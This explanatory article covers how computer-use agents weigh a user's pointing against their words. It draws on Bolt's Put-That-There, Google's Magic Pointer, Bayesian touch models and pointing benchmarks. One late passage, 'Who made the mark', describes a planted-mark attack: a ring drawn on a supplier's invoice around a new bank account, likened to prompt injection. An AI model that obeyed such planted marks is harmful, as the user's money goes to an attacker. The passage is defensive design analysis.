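# How computer-use agents should act when a user's pointing and words disagree

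## Pointing and speaking to a computer agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software on a user's behalf, through the screen, mouse and keyboard or through equivalent commands. The user asks for a result, such as a completed form or a tidier spreadsheet, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls to produce it. In October 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model that Willison (2025) described as working on the visible elements of an interface with a virtual mouse and keyboard. A similar ability later reached a consumer product, the Mac version of Google's AI assistant, Gemini. MacRumors (2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that the assistant could now use a person's apps, files and websites to complete tasks of several steps. It works in an isolated window, with a live preview in the chat, while the person does something else in the foreground.

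People mostly instruct computer-use agents in typed or spoken words, but they can also point. A user may rest the cursor on a file, circle a paragraph or highlight part of a photograph, then give a short instruction. Each of these is a pointing cue, and one that leaves a visible trace, like the circle or the highlight, is a mark. Pointing saves the user from having to describe the item. It also means the agent has two sources of information about which item the user means, the pointing and the words, and these do not always agree.

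### What the agent receives

Agents work in a loop. Software around the model captures the state of the screen, the model chooses an action, such as a click at a certain position, the software carries it out, and the loop repeats.

The capture is usually a screenshot. Many agents also receive a machine-readable list of screen elements, often the same list that programs supply to screen readers for blind users. Each entry gives an element's type, label and position, such as a button labeled "Save" at particular coordinates. With this list, the agent does not have to work out from pixels alone where one table row ends and the next begins.

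The user's instruction arrives as text, or as a transcript if the user spoke it. Pointing adds either the cursor's coordinates, which are a pair of numbers, or a copy of the screenshot with the user's mark drawn on it. The choice of format affects how well a model can interpret the cue. The model is typically a vision-language model, which accepts images and text together and produces text or actions.

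The user's pointing and words don't label the item they want changed. The screen holds many items the user might mean, and the agent has to choose one before it acts.

### Words that need something outside the sentence

"Delete the March hotel invoice" describes its target, so anyone who can see the spreadsheet can find the row. "Delete this" could refer to an invoice on one occasion and a holiday photograph on another. Linguists call words such as "this", "that", "here" and "there" deictic, because what they refer to depends on the situation in which someone uses them, including where the speaker is and what the speaker is pointing at. An agent that has only the text of "move this there" can't identify what to move or where to move it.

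Using a pointing hand to fill in what spoken words leave out goes back to the Architecture Machine Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bolt (1980), in *Put-That-There*, described a terminal the size of a small office. The user sat about eight feet from a wall-sized screen, wore a position sensor on one wrist, and spoke to a speech recogniser with an active vocabulary of up to 120 words. By talking and pointing, the user could create, move, copy, alter and delete coloured circles, squares and diamonds.

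Each command worked like a form with blanks. When the user said "Create a blue square there", the system filled in the location by reading the position of a small white cursor, which followed the user's arm, at the moment it recognised "there". Bolt called the word a "voice button" because saying it triggered this reading, so the user could pause for some time beforehand to aim. "That" worked the same way for objects. A user could say "Move the blue triangle to the right of the green square", or point at the triangle and say "Move that" without knowing its name. The delete command also accepted either a name ("the large blue circle") or "that" with a pointing arm. When the system identified an object, the object's colour faded briefly to show the user which one had been selected.

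Bolt gave no rule for a user who names one shape while pointing at another. The problem hardly arose in this design, because the system used pointing to resolve pronouns and didn't need it when the user named a shape in full. Going by Bolt's description, if a user had said "delete the large blue circle" while pointing at a yellow square, the system would presumably have deleted the blue circle.

In *Put-that-there*, a further summary of the project, Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed that speech recognition would never be fully accurate and looked for ways to make an imperfect recogniser useful. Their system could ask the user aloud about ambiguous input. They also proposed redundant channels, so that speech and gesture would carry some of the same information, and quick feedback, so that the user could correct a mistake by voice. Redundancy also makes conflict possible. If words and pointing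 each identify the object, a system can check one against the other, and sometimes they will disagree.

### The AI-enabled pointer and Magic Pointer

For the next four decades, mouse pointers in ordinary computers only reported a position, and the program underneath determined what a click there meant. In May 2026, Google DeepMind published experimental demonstrations of a pointer connected to Gemini. The Decoder's *From Prompt to Pointer Engineering* names Adrien Baranes and Rob Marchant as the researchers behind the proposal. Their design follows four principles, which press reports from that month quote at some length.

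- The pointer should work inside whatever program the user already has open. According to Li, in *DeepMind details Googlebook ‘Magic Pointer’ with demos you can try*, the researchers' complaint was that a typical AI tool sits in its own window, so that users have to carry their material over to it.
- Pointing should take over much of the work of a written prompt. The system captures the text and images around the pointer, and the user no longer has to describe them.
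- Users should be able to talk in shorthand, with requests like "Fix this" or "Move that here".
- The system should turn pixels into things a person can act on, such as places, dates and objects. A paused frame in a travel video becomes a booking link for the restaurant it shows.

In its project summary, Google DeepMind describes the pointer as an experimental interface that accepts shorthand commands by voice or text across applications. Li's examples include hovering over a table of statistics and asking for a pie chart, and highlighting a recipe and asking to double the ingredients. The designer Josh Clark tried the public demonstrations, one for editing an image and one for finding a place on a map. In *Reimagining the Mouse Pointer for the AI Era* (2026), he reported "some jank and a bit of delay" but thought the concept was sound. He compared it to Circle to Search, an Android feature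 that looks up whatever the user circles on a phone screen.

Google announced two products based on this research. One was a feature of Gemini in Chrome, the assistant inside Google's web browser. The feature let users select several products on a page and ask for a comparison. Google said it was available from that day, though Android Authority's reporters could not yet find it in their own browsers (*Googlebooks' Magic Pointer is also coming to Gemini in Chrome*).

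The other product was Magic Pointer, a headline feature of the Googlebook, a new line of laptops from Acer, ASUS, Dell, HP and Lenovo. The user wiggles the cursor to activate it, then points at something to get what Google calls "quick, contextual suggestions". Pointing at a date in an email, for example, brings up an offer to arrange a meeting. Pre-orders opened on 21 September 2026, and the first laptops were due on 4 October (Ingraham, 2026, *Google's pitch for Googlebooks*). Reviewers have since been lukewarm about the operating system as a whole. After more than a week's use, Li (2026, *Googlebook OS review*) called it "a rough first take", and at the end of October Ingraham (2026, *Everything you need to know about Googlebooks*) still thought it needed a lot of work.

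In a September interview reported by Keverenge (2026) in *Here's what Magic Pointer processes on your Googlebook*, Alexander Kuscher, who runs Google's laptop and tablet products, described a process with two stages. Once the user activates the pointer, the laptop identifies and highlights the selectable items on the screen, such as an email, an image or a block of text. Content goes to a larger model in Google's data centres only when the user selects it and asks Gemini to do something with it. If the user asks whether an email is spam, to use Kuscher's example, the laptop recognises that the item is an email and the remote model determines whether it is spam.

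Android Authority's *Magic Pointer app teardown uncovers how this Googlebook tool actually works* (2026) extracted the software's instructions to Gemini from a pre-release copy in July. Gemini should look at the region the user has selected, predict what the user wants to do next, and offer at most three suggestions of no more than 45 characters each. It should offer fewer if the context is ambiguous and fewer than three would help. Most of the suggestions are harmless (summarise this thread, translate this paragraph), but one category covers actions such as sending messages, making reservations and changing system settings. Google may have altered these instructions before the laptops shipped.

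In all the published examples, the user's words leave out what they refer to, and pointing supplies it. Google's announcement, Google DeepMind's summary and the reports by Li, Android Authority and The Decoder give no rule for a user who points at one thing and names another. The marketing language implies that pointing decides the target: "just point, and the AI knows exactly which word", paragraph or part of an image the user needs help with. Kuscher's account of the mechanism also suggests this, since the user's selection determines what the remote model receives. If only the selected item is sent, the model might notice that the request names a different item, but it could not compare the two to judge which fits the request better.

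As long as the pointer only makes suggestions, a mistake of this kind does little harm. If "Draft a reply" appears next to the wrong email, the user can ignore it. Clark distinguishes copilots, which stand by until there is a chance to help, from agents, to which people delegate. An agent that has accepted a job makes changes itself, and the user may be looking at another window when it does.

### A circle on one row, the name of another

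Suppose a user keeps travel expenses in a spreadsheet, with the March hotel invoice in row 13 and the April hotel invoice in row 14. The user circles row 14 and types "delete the March hotel invoice".

Row 14 is the pointed-at item, the candidate identified by the pointing cue alone, and row 13 is the named item, the candidate identified by the words alone. The agent needs to find the intended target, the item the user wants it to act on, and neither cue is guaranteed to identify it. The user may have meant row 13 and drawn the circle one row too low, or meant row 14 and typed "March" while thinking of April. Either would be a slip, an error in carrying out a clear intention. The user could even have wanted some other row and made two slips.

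The command does not help the agent choose, because both rows are hotel invoices, both can be deleted, and the sentence would make sense with either month in it. If the agent guesses wrong, the result is a wrong-target action, in which the agent correctly does what it was asked to do, but to something other than the intended target. Most spreadsheets have an undo command, but a user who doesn't notice the mistake won't use it and may submit an expense claim with the wrong hotel bill missing.

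The disagreement between the circle and the sentence is awkward for the agent, but it is also the only warning that something may be wrong. If the user had circled row 14 and typed "delete this", the agent would have deleted row 14, and nothing in the input would have shown whether the circle was a slip. If the user had typed the full sentence and drawn nothing, the agent would have deleted row 13, again with no sign of a mistake if "March" was the wrong word.

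An agent could adopt any of four simple policies.

- Follow the words. The agent deletes row 13 and disregards the circle. This goes wrong whenever the user has typed the wrong month.
- Follow the pointing. The agent deletes row 14 and treats "March" as a mistake. This goes wrong whenever the circle has landed on the wrong row.
- Always ask. The agent deletes nothing and puts a clarifying question to the user, for example "Do you mean the March invoice in row 13 or the April invoice in row 14?" Every such disagreement then costs the user an interruption, including the ones that a human assistant would have resolved at a glance.
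- Weigh the two. The agent estimates how likely each candidate is to be the intended target, given the circle, the words and whatever else it knows, and lets the estimate and the cost of a mistake decide what happens next. It may act at once. It may show a preview, for instance by highlighting row 13 and leaving the user a few seconds to stop the deletion. Or it may ask, as under the third policy, but only when the evidence is too even or the damage from a wrong guess too great.

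## Reading a cursor, circle or highlight

To weigh a user's pointing against their words, an agent needs a list of possible targets with a likelihood for each. A target's likelihood is the probability that the user would have produced this particular cue if they meant that target. An agent that converts a circle straight into "row 14" loses the difference between a loop drawn neatly around row 14 and one that straddles rows 13 and 14. Only the ratios between likelihoods matter. If the user would be ten times as likely to draw this circle when they meant row 14 as when they meant row 13, the circle favors row 14 by ten to one, and the agent can combine that ratio with the evidence from the words.

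### Listing the candidates

In *TACTILE*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) built a software layer that prepares such a list for desktop agents. It starts with the elements that programs describe to screen readers and adds lines of text recognised in the screenshot. Where neither source helps, as in a drawing canvas or a remote desktop window, it uses regions of the image. When a recognised line of text overlaps a listed button, the software merges them into one candidate. It then ranks the candidates by properties such as whether they are visible, enabled and clearly named.

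The coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of Mac tasks with this layer, up from 41.1% without it. The gain was larger in programs with good element descriptions (45.2% to 55.3%) than in programs with poor ones (27.8% to 33.3%).

The ranking covers what an agent can usefully act on, and the agent still has to take the user's pointing into account. Liu and colleagues warn that real programs often supply incomplete, outdated or misleading descriptions, and the agent can't choose an item missing from the list, however carefully the user circles it.

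### How deliberate each cue is

How much a cue should shift the likelihoods depends on why the user might have produced it. The common cues are listed below, roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. A resting cursor. The cursor has to be somewhere, and the user may simply have left it there after the last click.
2. A hover timed with speech. If the cursor arrives on an item as the user says "this", the timing suggests that the user chose the position. Bolt's terminal relied on the same coincidence.
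3. A text selection. It takes a press, a drag and a release, and the program can report exactly which characters the user selected. But people also select text to copy it, or out of habit while reading.
4. A drawn circle. There is little reason to draw one on a screen except to indicate something. The outline may still be rough, so a circle is good evidence that the user was pointing and weaker evidence of exactly where.

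Eye-tracking research shows that a resting cursor can mean little. In *User See, User Point*, Huang, White and Buscher (2012) recorded the gaze and cursor positions of 36 people, each doing 32 web searches, and measured the distance between the two during different kinds of behaviour.

| What the cursor was doing | Share of time | Median distance from gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Staying still for at least a second | 58.8% | 233 pixels |
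| Moving while the user examined the page | 32.9% | 167 pixels |
| Following a line of text | 2.5% | 150 pixels |
| Moving in the second before a click | 5.7% | 77 pixels |
| Clicking | – | 74 pixels |

A spreadsheet row is usually about 20 pixels high, so 233 pixels spans more than eleven rows, although some of the distance in the study was sideways. The study measured where people looked, which is only a rough guide to their intended target. Even when they clicked, people were typically looking 74 pixels away from the cursor, though most of those clicks presumably hit the intended target.

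The cursor also lagged behind the eyes, by about 700 milliseconds on average and by at least 250 for every participant. Nobody in the study was speaking to a computer, but the delay suggests that when a user says "this", the cursor may still be on its way to the target. It would be safer for an agent to look at where the cursor was for about a second before and after the word, and to favour the place where it settles.

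Some people kept the cursor within about 130 pixels of their gaze on average and others within about 280, and neither age nor gender explained the difference to a statistically significant degree. Huang and colleagues estimated gaze better by also using the time since the page loaded and the time since the cursor last moved, which cut the typical error from 237 pixels to 186. A computer-use agent could likewise track how long the cursor has been still and spread the likelihood more evenly over the candidates as that time grows.

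### How far pointing misses

Deliberate pointing misses too, and the standard model treats the landing points as a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the centre of the target. In 2013 Bi and Zhai, in *Bayesian Touch*, worked this out for fingers on touchscreens. In one dimension, the likelihood of landing at point s when the target is t is

P(s | t) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−(s − c)² / 2σ²), with σ² = αW² + σₐ²

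Here c is the centre of the target, W is its width and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the landing points scatter. The term αW² grows with the target because people aim less carefully at large targets. The term σₐ² is the imprecision of the fingertip itself, which is the same for targets of any size.

If every candidate is equally probable beforehand, the best choice is the one with the highest likelihood. Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a distance to minimise, (s − c)² / 2σ² + ln σ, which Bi and Zhai called the Bayesian Touch Distance. Otherwise, the agent adds −ln P(t) to each candidate's distance, and this term can include evidence from the user's words.

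To measure the constants, Bi and Zhai had 18 people tap circles between 2 and 10 millimetres wide on a phone. In the vertical direction, α was 0.0108 and σₐ² was 1.33 square millimetres. Applying these values to table rows is an approximation, since the targets were circles. With rows 7 millimetres high, about 1% of taps would land on a neighbouring row, compared with about 5% for 5-millimetre rows and about 21% for 3-millimetre rows. Hardly any taps would land further away. Misses increase because, as row height falls from 7 to 3 millimetres, the scatter falls only from 1.36 to 1.19 millimetres, while the distance from a row's centre to its edge falls from 3.5 to 1.5 millimetres.

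A second experiment, with 18 other people, surrounded each target with distractors half a millimetre away. Phones normally count a tap only if it lands inside the visible boundary, and that rule failed in 19.6% of selections. The Bayesian rule failed in 5.9%, and a simpler rule, which assigned taps in the gaps to the circle with the nearest centre, failed in 6.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from assigning those taps to some target.

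The formula also shows why an agent should keep the likelihoods. Suppose the rows are 5 millimetres high and the user taps row 14. A tap in the exact middle of the row is about 2,500 times as likely if the target was row 14 as it is if the target was row 13. A tap a quarter of a millimetre below the boundary with row 13 is only about twice as likely. An agent that records only the row loses this difference, because both taps are on row 14.

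Bi and Zhai consider the fixed part, σₐ², negligible for a mouse. If people aim as carefully as is usually assumed, about 96% of landing points then fall inside the target, whatever its size. Small rows therefore mostly slow careful mouse users down. Hurried users will miss more often, again mostly by one row.

A ratio of 2,500 to one is still far too high for an agent to act on, because the model accounts only for slips of the hand. Someone who misreads the table can tap the middle of the wrong row, but the formula gives that almost no probability. The experiments couldn't have measured such mistakes, because a green circle marked the target in every trial. An agent should therefore reserve some probability for the chance that the user aimed accurately at the wrong thing, and it would need data from real use to decide how much.

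### Scoring a circle

A circle covers an area, so the agent can compare it with the rectangle that each screen element occupies. Suppose rows are 20 pixels high, and a user who means to circle row 14 draws a loop 36 pixels high, slightly too far up. The loop encloses the full height of row 14, 12 pixels of row 13 and 4 pixels of row 15. If we treat the loop as a rectangle, row 14 fills 56% of it, row 13 fills 33% and row 15 fills 11%.

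An agent can score an element by the share of the loop that it fills or by the share of the element that lies inside the loop. The second score penalises long rows, because few people would circle a whole row. A common compromise in computer vision is intersection over union, the overlapping area divided by the total area that the two shapes cover together. If each row contains a cell as wide as the loop, the cell in row 14 scores 0.56, the one in row 13 0.27 and the one in row 15 0.08.

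The exact formula for matching a gesture to an object may matter little. In *A Multimodal Depth-Aware Method for Embodied Reference Understanding*, Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to choose between objects that two models proposed in photographs of people pointing. Choosing the object nearest the pointing line scored 75.5 on their accuracy measure, choosing the one that overlapped the line most scored 75.9, and adjusting the overlap for the object's size scored 75.1. This is only indirect evidence about circles, because a line from an outstretched arm is a different shape from a loop on a spreadsheet.

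To convert these scores into likelihoods, a developer could ask people to circle known items and record how often each degree of overlap occurs for the target and for its neighbours. If neighbours often score 0.27 when the target scores 0.56, a score of 0.27 is weak grounds for ruling an item out.

### Passing a mark to the model

The agent's software can do this scoring itself or pass the mark to the model. The four main ways of passing it each lose some information.

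Drawing the mark on the screenshot works with any model that accepts images. *VLM-FO1* (2025) describes models that accept circles, arrows and freehand scribbles drawn this way. But the mark can cover the label it points to, and the model has to distinguish the user's circle from circles already in the document. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that changing a marker's style could change accuracy by up to 21% on the same images and questions. On one depth perception test, the small model InternVL3-8B ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when the markers were squares instead of circles.

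A mask is a second image, the same size as the screenshot, that shows only which pixels the user marked, so the screenshot itself stays clean. According to the survey *LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* (2026), masks preserve irregular shapes and fine boundaries better than boxes do. However, the model needs a component trained to read masks, which an ordinary model may not have. *SAMTok* (2026) reduces this need by converting a mask into special tokens that a model can process like words.

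A mask can also merge separate cues. *CAPE* (Eyiokur, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) represented pointing as a heatmap, an image that is brightest along the pointing line and fades away from it. It used one line from the head through the fingertip and another from the wrist through the fingertip, and the two sometimes led to different objects. Combining both lines in one heatmap gave worse results than using the head line alone. Training a separate network for each line and choosing between their answers worked better.

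Coordinates are compact, and any language model can take them as text. But they reduce a loop to a box, so the box for a diagonal loop around three icons may include several others. They also involve rounding. *Synthetic Visual Genome* (2025) rescales every image to a grid from 0 to 1,000, so each horizontal step is nearly 4 pixels on a screen 3,840 pixels wide. That is harmless for a table row but could matter for a single letter. A more serious risk is confusing coordinate systems. Liu and colleagues describe agents that mix up pixels in the screenshot, scaled pixels on a high-resolution display and positions on the whole desktop. If two of these systems differ by a factor of two, confusing them puts the circle on a different part of the page.

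Matching the mark to a listed element gives the model something like "row 14, April hotel invoice", which it can easily compare with the user's words. Magic Pointer works similarly, first identifying the selectable items on the screen. The match doesn't show the model how close a neighbouring item was to being chosen, unless the software also passes on the other candidates and their scores. Matching doesn't work for things that no program lists, such as a face in a photograph. For a spreadsheet, a short list of scored elements and a clean screenshot give the agent most of what it needs.

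### How well models read pointing

When software can't resolve the cue, the agent depends on the model's vision. The most detailed test of this is EgoPoint-Bench, from *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which tests pointing by hand. It consists of questions about images that show a hand pointing at something, seen from the viewpoint of someone wearing smart glasses.

Most of the images are simulated. The software picks an object in one of 1,838 virtual scenes, places a camera at eye height within about three metres of it, and turns one of 42 model hands towards it. It then traces a line from the fingertip to the object and discards the image if anything blocks the line. This produced 10,567 question-and-answer pairs with a known target. Another 1,162 came from eight volunteers, who wore smart glasses in shops, homes, zoos and streets, pointed at things that interested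 them and named them.

The questions cover what the object is, its function or state, its position and any text on it, and some contain false assumptions. The wording that refers to the object has three levels, from most to least explicit. It mentions the gesture ("the object I am pointing at"), mentions only a place ("that thing over there"), or is just "this".

Closed commercial models scored about 60% overall: 62.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, 62.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, 59.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 58.8% for GPT-5 mini. Three volunteers who answered 1,000 of the questions scored 95.9%, and random guessing gave 30.2%. Mentioning the gesture in the question did not reliably help. On simulated images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.0% when the question mentioned pointing and 59.5% when it used only "this", while GPT-5 mini did slightly better when the question mentioned pointing.

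Li and colleagues then examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The two most common errors were choosing something close to the finger instead of following the direction it pointed, and ignoring the gesture and choosing something that stood out in the scene. In one photograph the user pointed at a white jacket, but the fingertip appeared nearer to a brown one, and both models chose wrongly.

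Fine-tuning open models, or training them further on a specific task, raised overall scores by between 15 and 25 percentage points using the simulated images alone. Qwen3-VL-8B went from 58.2% to 77.8%, and its fine-tuned version corrected between 57% and 72% of the errors in the categories examined.

The gains on real photographs were smaller. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 58.1% to 72.0%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro without fine-tuning. Part of that gain came from questions with false assumptions, where its score rose from 53% to 89%. On basic questions about what the object was, it rose from 48% to 60%. An older open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, gained only one point on those basic questions. So the training seems to have helped some models more with rejecting false assumptions than with identifying what a real finger is pointing at.

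A mark on a screen is easier to read than a pointing hand, because a circle lies on top of what it indicates, while the hand's target may be metres beyond the fingertip. An agent can still make versions of the two common errors on a screen, by choosing the item beside the mark or by ignoring the mark.

The tested models are now several releases old, and later studies measure related skills. *VistaRef* (2026) offers 15,455 images of pointing hands and pairs every image with the same written request, so it tests only how well a model reads the gesture. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) asked Qwen3-VL which of 16 objects a speaker meant. The version with 4 billion parameters scored 12.9% from the transcript, 12.8% from the transcript and a clip of the gesture together, and 6.1% from the clip alone, which is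 no better than chance. A much larger version also gained almost nothing from the clip. This task was harder than reading a circle because gestures in conversation can describe an object as well as point at it. Qwen3-VL is also not among the strongest current models.

The strongest models still have trouble seeing. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles solved by clicking and dragging. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Across the models tested, every click and drag landed where the model had aimed it, but misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of the failures. Misjudged depth was the leading cause, a problem that doesn't arise in a spreadsheet. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures from 24 models on intuitive visual questions and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent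 weaknesses on 2,876 questions that people find easy.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The prompts came in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to get every variant right across repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already failed, so it overstates how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Still, a model that reads a circle correctly may later misread a nearly identical one, and more reasoning time may not prevent it.

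On most screens the agent can avoid much of this risk. Its software has the coordinates of the mark and, in many programs, the rectangle each row occupies, so it can compute exactly how much the mark overlaps each row and give the model those figures. In a photograph or a drawing canvas, the agent has to rely on the model's visual estimate of what the mark covers, so it should spread the likelihood more widely over the items near the mark.

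## Telling real disagreement from apparent disagreement

An agent can identify the circled row correctly and still misunderstand why the user circled it. If a user circles row 14 and types "move the March hotel invoice below this", the words refer to a different row from the circle, but the two don't conflict because the circle shows where the invoice should go. The agent should rule out cases like this before it looks for a mistake.

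### Target, destination or reference point

In *DeicticVLA*, Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to follow clicks on a camera image and sorted the clicked objects into three roles. A target is the object to pick up or move, a goal is the place to put it, and a reference helps locate another object. In "put the tea next to this on the tray", the bottle the user clicks is a reference, so the robot should leave it alone.

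The same roles occur on a screen. A circled row is the target in "delete this", the destination in "move the March invoice here" and a reference point in "delete the one above this". *From Speech-to-Spatial* (2026) describes people guiding a partner through tasks on a shared screen. When the partner couldn't find an item, the instructor gave directions using the partner's mouse cursor as a reference point instead.

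A mark rarely shows whether it indicates the object to move (the target) or the place to put it (the goal). Yanagida and colleagues compared four ways of passing clicks to a robot's model, and all four drew targets and goals the same way. With two clicks and no words, the robot still put familiar toys into the right basket in 30 of 40 trials, presumably because toys normally go into baskets and not the other way round. A computer-use agent can't infer the roles this way when both marks are on spreadsheet rows.

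The wording of a request usually shows whether the user is pointing at the item to act on, a destination, or a reference point. "Move" needs an item and a destination, so if the words name the item, the mark probably shows the destination. "Delete" needs only an item, so the mark is probably meant to show that item. A preposition before "this", such as "above" or "next to", suggests that the mark shows a reference point.

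Drawn marks can do more than point at a target. In *Inkitiate* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 18 people instructed an agent by handwriting and drawing on a canvas. Of the 181 requests they made during free exploration, 39.2% used marks to pick out a target or the scope of the request, 9.4% to show a layout and 6.1% to connect items. An arrow could point at a detail, link two ideas or show where an answer should go. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) also notes that an arrow often stands for a relationship between two things. According to *Just Like This* (2026), hand movements can also convey a path or a manner, as when a user traces a curve and says "move the logo like this".

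### Part and whole

People often point at part of what they mean. They circle an icon and mean the file, or circle one cell and mean the row. *Combining Deictic Gestures and Natural Language for Referent Identification* (Kobsa, Allgayer and colleagues, 1986) described XTRA, a system that dealt with this on a tax form, where the user typed sentences and pointed with a mouse.

Kobsa and colleagues distinguished the region a user points at from the region the user means. The two regions may be identical or adjacent, or the first may lie inside the second. People point beside a field because they aren't paying attention, or on purpose to avoid covering the figures in it. Similarly, an underline drawn just beneath row 13 of a spreadsheet can fall inside row 14.

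XTRA stored the form as a hierarchy, with fields grouped into lines and lines into larger groups. Each gesture covered an area of the screen, and the user could choose how precise it was. The system scored each field by how much of it the area covered, then added the larger units containing those fields as candidates. It scored larger units higher when the gesture was vaguer, because people tend to point more loosely at larger things. It then rescored every candidate using the user's noun and verb and the conversation so far.

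In their worked example, the form lists $80 in membership fees for a professional organisation and, further down, $40 for a charitable one. The user points near the first amount and asks about adding $15 in dues to "these membership fees". Based on pointing alone, the best-scoring single field is the amount on the line below the professional fees. The words "membership fees" rule out that line, the verb "add" requires a number, and the recent conversation favours fees already mentioned, so XTRA selects the $80. The user's wording corrects a pointing error of one line, much like the one that may have happened in the expenses spreadsheet. Kobsa and colleagues give no error rates, so the example doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

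Current agents still have this trouble. *VISUALSKILL* (2026) found that agents working from written guides often clicked the wrong region when a phrase also named the surrounding element, as in "Save at the bottom of the dialog." In a study by Wang and colleagues, a participant asked about one song in a text box and got an answer covering all eight songs in it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had misread the reference or made a mistake later.

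The agent can check whether one item contains the other by looking up both in the program's list of screen elements. If so, the pointing and the words agree about the place and differ only about how much of it the user means. The verb and noun often settle that. For example, "make this bold" suits a cell, while "delete this expense" suits a row.

### Pointing at one thing to mean another

A user can also point at one thing to talk about another thing connected with it. Nunberg (1993), in *Indexicality and Deixis*, calls this deferred reference. In one example, a shopkeeper points at two sample plates and says that "these" are at the warehouse and "those" are in stock. Both samples are in the shop, but the shopkeeper is talking about the plates they represent.

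A user might circle a bar in a chart and say "correct this figure", meaning the cell that holds the number, or point at a colleague's photograph and say "send her the report". In the 1987 XTRA project paper *Natural and Simulated Pointing*, Schmauks found that pointing at a single form field can mean several things. "What is to be entered here?" is about the field, "I want to increase this sum" is about the entry, and "Are these expenses to be verified?" is about the expenses the entry represents.

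Nunberg argues that deferred reference works, roughly, when both people know how the thing pointed at is connected to the thing meant, and when that connection distinguishes the thing meant from the alternatives. Pointing at a newspaper can identify the company that owns it. Pointing at a novel can identify its author but not usually its publisher, since people don't tell publishers apart by individual novels.

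Nunberg also observes that speakers' words describe the thing they mean, even when they point at something else. Someone pointing at a book to talk about its author says "that writer". A noun that doesn't fit the item pointed at may therefore be normal. The agent should look for a familiar link from that item to something the noun does fit, such as from a chart bar to its data or a thumbnail to its file.

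### Exceptions and limits

When a user circles a row and says "delete everything except this", the circle marks the only row to keep. If the agent overlooks "except", it deletes that row.

*On Representing Salience and Reference in Multimodal Human-Computer Interaction* (Kehler, Martin and colleagues) gives examples from a map for planning a trip to Toronto. A user crosses out a hotel near a highway, and the hotel disappears from the map. Later the user points at one hotel and asks for the price of "the other hotel", meaning one they had circled earlier.

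The agent should consider this reading when the user uses words such as "except", "other", "only" and "keep". It should take particular care with crosses, because a cross drawn through row 14 alongside the words "delete the March hotel invoice" could mean "leave this one" or "this one too".

A mark can also limit where the agent should look. If the user draws a loop around all the hotel invoices and types "delete the March one", the loop shows which invoices to search and the words specify which of them to delete.

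### When the screen has changed

An agent may receive a circle and a sentence together even though the user produced them at different times. Suppose the user circles the March invoice in row 14, and a colleague then deletes a row above it in the shared spreadsheet. The March invoice moves up to row 13, and the April invoice moves into row 14, under the circle. The agent now has a circle on April and a sentence about March, although the user made no mistake. Scrolling by one row would have the same effect if the circle stayed fixed to the screen.

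*Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, explains that after a small shift in layout, the same coordinates can land on a different element. Agents that could read a page's structure handled such shifts better, but they were still vulnerable when an element's content changed. Recording only "row 14" has the same weakness, because that row can hold a different invoice after someone sorts the table. The agent should also record what the row contained when the user pointed.

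*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) measured how much an updated position can help with an agent's own clicks. The agent had to click a balloon that kept moving while the agent decided where to click. At the higher speeds, the agent never succeeded. When the software replaced the planned position with the balloon's latest one just before the click, the agent succeeded every time, although the model took just as long. The paper didn't test users' marks, but the same remedy should work for a user's circle on a row that has moved.

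When users speak, the agent must also match each gesture to the right phrase. Kehler and colleagues note that a gesture may come before, during or after the words it belongs to. In Schmauks's example, a user asks "What is this sum above the last entry?" and clicks late, so the click meant for "this sum" arrives with "the last entry". *Listening with the Eyes* (2026) tests commands such as "put this in it", which a model can resolve only by matching each phrase to a brief pointing movement. The paper suggests that some interfaces may hide the timing information a model needs.

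The software should store the time of every gesture and word, and a screenshot from the moment of pointing. If the item the user pointed to in that screenshot fits the words, there is no disagreement.

### Who made the mark

Documents contain many marks that weren't meant for the agent, such as a reviewer's red ring or a row highlighted during last year's audit. The agent's own software may add more. The system in *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) overlays markers on buttons and other controls so that a model can refer to each one by its label. A model that mistakes any of these marks for the user's pointing may report a conflict that the user didn't create.

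Someone could also draw a mark to mislead the agent. The agent works with the user's permissions, so anyone whose marks it obeys can use those permissions. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice with a ring drawn around a new bank account number, and the user tells the agent to "pay this into the usual account". If the agent thinks the user drew the ring, it may decide that the pointing and the words conflict and consider paying the new account. Attackers already plant written instructions for agents in web pages and emails, a technique known as prompt injection, and a planted ring would exploit the same weakness. The agent should treat a mark inside a document as part of the document's content, with no authority over the agent's actions.

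An agent can't reliably tell who made a mark from how it looks. For *GeoDial* (2026), a collection of tutoring conversations about geometry, annotators highlighted diagrams in green because it was the rarest basic colour in them. This makes a highlight less likely to be mistaken for part of the diagram, but anyone can draw in green. *AnnoSketch* (2026) gives the model a clean chart and the user's drawn-on copy as separate images, so the model can identify what was added. An agent could do the same by capturing the screen just before the user starts drawing.

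The software's record of the strokes it received from the user's pen or mouse is better evidence. If a ring on the screen matches no recorded stroke, the agent should not count it as the user's pointing. The ring still matters if the user's words refer to it, as in "delete the invoice that Priya circled".

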